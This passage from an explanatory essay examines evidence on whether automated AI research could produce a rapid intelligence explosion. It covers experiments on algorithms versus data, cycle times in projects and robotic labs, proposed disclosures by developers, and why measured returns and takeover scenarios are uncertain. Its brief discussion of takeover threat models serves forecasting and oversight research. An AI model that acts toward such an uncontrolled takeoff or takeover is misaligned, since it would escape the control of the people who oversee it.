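A second experiment would separate the effects of better algorithms and better data. Researchers could train four models, one for each combination of old or new algorithms with old or new data. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, another Epoch AI post, suggests that better data may account for most of what people call algorithmic progress. An AI could edit a program in seconds, but it would have to wait for any new data it needed from laboratories or people.

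The third proposal is to test improvements on models of different sizes. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* reports that new algorithms from 2012 to 2023 brought larger gains in larger models, so tests on small models would undervalue some of them. Researchers could check whether a theory fitted to small runs correctly predicts the ranking of, say, 20 methods in runs a thousand times larger.

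Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that only a few organisations can afford tests at the largest scale. One reader objected that it would be better to study what stops AI from doing the research at all, such as its need for large amounts of data and its trouble learning on the job. We would learn more from studying those obstacles about when a takeoff could start, but more from the experiments about how long it could last.

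### Timing projects and laboratories

Tests of AI usually record whether a model succeeds, but not how long the whole job takes. A project log could record how much time went into thinking, computing, waiting for people and correcting mistakes. The log should continue until somebody accepts the result, because work that passes automatic tests may still need fixing. METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written solutions that pass the tests in a well-known programming benchmark.

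A developer could easily estimate how much of a project's time goes to thinking by running the same project with Claude Opus 5 at its ordinary speed and in its fast mode, which is 2.5 times as fast. Suppose the project takes ten days at ordinary speed. If the faster run took four days, thinking would account for almost all of the original time. If it took nine days, thinking would account for less than two of the original ten, and even an AI that thought infinitely fast would need more than eight days.

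Robotic laboratories offer similar evidence about physical work. In 2020, Benjamin Burger and colleagues at the University of Liverpool described a mobile robot that ran 688 chemistry experiments in eight days while searching for a better catalyst. It ran them in batches of 16, so each batch took about four and a half hours on average. The best mixture it found was about six times as active as the starting one.

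At that pace, the hundred successive versions in the earlier timetable for self-replicating technology would take 19 days instead of 400. But the robot mixed ingredients that people had chosen and supplied, and its test was quick. A laboratory that had to grow cells or make new equipment between tests would be much slower.

An automated laboratory can also fail to check its results reliably. In 2023, the developers of A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, reported that it had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Other chemists re-examined the measurements and concluded that it had discovered no new materials. A fair measure of cycle time would include the time needed to confirm a result independently.

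### What developers could disclose

AI companies hold most of the evidence about the feedback loop. In September 2026, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, asked governments to consider making them report it. The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped to found modern AI, and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. They want companies to report to governments and independent auditors on:

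- how much compute, data, training time and tasks that AI can't do slow down their research
- how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers
- what share of research contributions comes from AI
- how fast their algorithms are becoming more efficient
- how they decide to give AI a larger role in research, how they supervise it and what has gone wrong

Ord wants companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. This would be the most direct evidence about a takeoff in days. Such a takeoff would become much more plausible if post-training cycles fell from months to weeks and then to hours while each still brought a large gain, but not if they got shorter only because each one achieved less.

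Chan and colleagues think that an explosion is possible and deserves urgent preparation, but they call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed. They have no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow it. They note that the 90 per cent intervals for the returns to research are wide, extending below 1 in two of the three fields and as low as 0.38 in one. The estimates may be too high because software progress relied on growing compute, or too low because they leave out post-training.

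They also calculate how fast an explosion could be if only diminishing returns held it back. Software efficiency now doubles about every 4.5 months. With averages of the estimates from papers, each doubling would take 76 per cent as long as the last, and progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months. If the pattern continued, the doubling time would fall to a day after about 19 months and 18 doublings, when software would be about 260,000 times as efficient. Even this calculation, which leaves out training time and compute limits, does not produce a takeoff within days of full automation.

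The averages include a *λ* of 1.4, but Jones's model allows at most 1. If *λ* were 1 and its ratio to *β* stayed the same, progress would take about 23 months to become ten times as fast. Chan and colleagues themselves warn that economists have tested such models mainly on growth of a few per cent a year.

Their remaining doubts are about what happens after an explosion. AI might become superhuman in mathematics or hacking long before it became generally superhuman, which would give people more time to respond. Even a generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much if it had to wait for experiments, specialised materials and regulators.

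### What measured returns can tell us

Ord argues that even if a company disclosed everything, returns well above 1 would not prove that a singularity was coming, and returns below 1 would not rule one out. Whether ability reaches infinity depends on how it grows at every higher level, including levels nobody has observed.

For example, suppose an AI's ability starts at 1 and grows according to d*A*/d*t* = *A*², with time in years. Measurements would show *r* = 2 up to an ability of 1,000, but if growth then became exponential, there would be no singularity. Another AI might have *r* = 0.5 up to the same level and *r* = 2 afterwards. It would be heading for a singularity even though every measurement up to that level suggested that its growth was not explosive.

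The first AI would still be extremely fast. It would reach 1,000 after about a year, and from then on its ability would double every six hours. The time needed to get from one level of ability, *A*₁, to another, *A*₂, is:

time = ∫ d*A*/*f*(*A*), from *A*₁ to *A*₂

Here *f*(*A*) is the rate of growth at ability *A*. To calculate how long a takeoff lasts, we need this rate only between human level and the chosen end point. But all current data come from AI that still needs people to do much of its research, so any estimate of the rate once AI no longer needs this much help is an extrapolation.

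Ord still counts measured returns above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and returns below 1 as some evidence against. He also suggests looking at whether the returns are rising or falling and how far generation times can shrink. A company that reported both every few months would provide much better evidence than a single estimate of the returns.

### Curves, precedents and stories

Curves fitted to a few points are a poor substitute for such data. According to Chan and colleagues, AI's time horizon, the length of task it can complete, used to double every seven months but has doubled about every three months since 2024. Going from 16-hour tasks to 500-hour tasks (about three months of full-time work) requires five doublings, which would take about 15 months at the recent pace and almost three years at the older one. The curve may also measure something narrower than it seems to. Ord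 points out that an AI with an infinite time horizon might still lack creativity or learn slowly. *State of play of AI progress*, on the blog Interconnects, warns against treating fast gains on many separate tests as a single trend of rising intelligence.

The lack of any precedent for such a fast advance is weak evidence about research without people. The closest parallel is probably chip design, where better computers have helped engineers design better computers for decades without an explosion in progress. Chan and colleagues point out that the computers did only a small part of that work, whereas AI might do all of it. A better test of this argument would be whether progress speeds up as AI takes over a larger share of the research.

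Analogies with evolution and reactors have a similar weakness. Each cycle of the feedback loop took our ancestors roughly 25 years, the average generation of neutrons in Fermi's pile took about a tenth of a second, and there is no reason to expect AI development to match either. An analogy can suggest what to measure, as the reactor does by drawing attention to delayed neutrons, but it can't show how long a cycle of AI development would take.

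Detailed scenarios can also mislead, because each added detail makes a story easier to picture but less likely to be true. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked a second group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be broken off. The second group gave the higher probability, although its scenario required both events. A detailed takeover story is likewise unlikely to happen exactly as told, even if a takeover itself is likely. But if a scenario includes how long each step takes, researchers can at least check those estimates one at a time.
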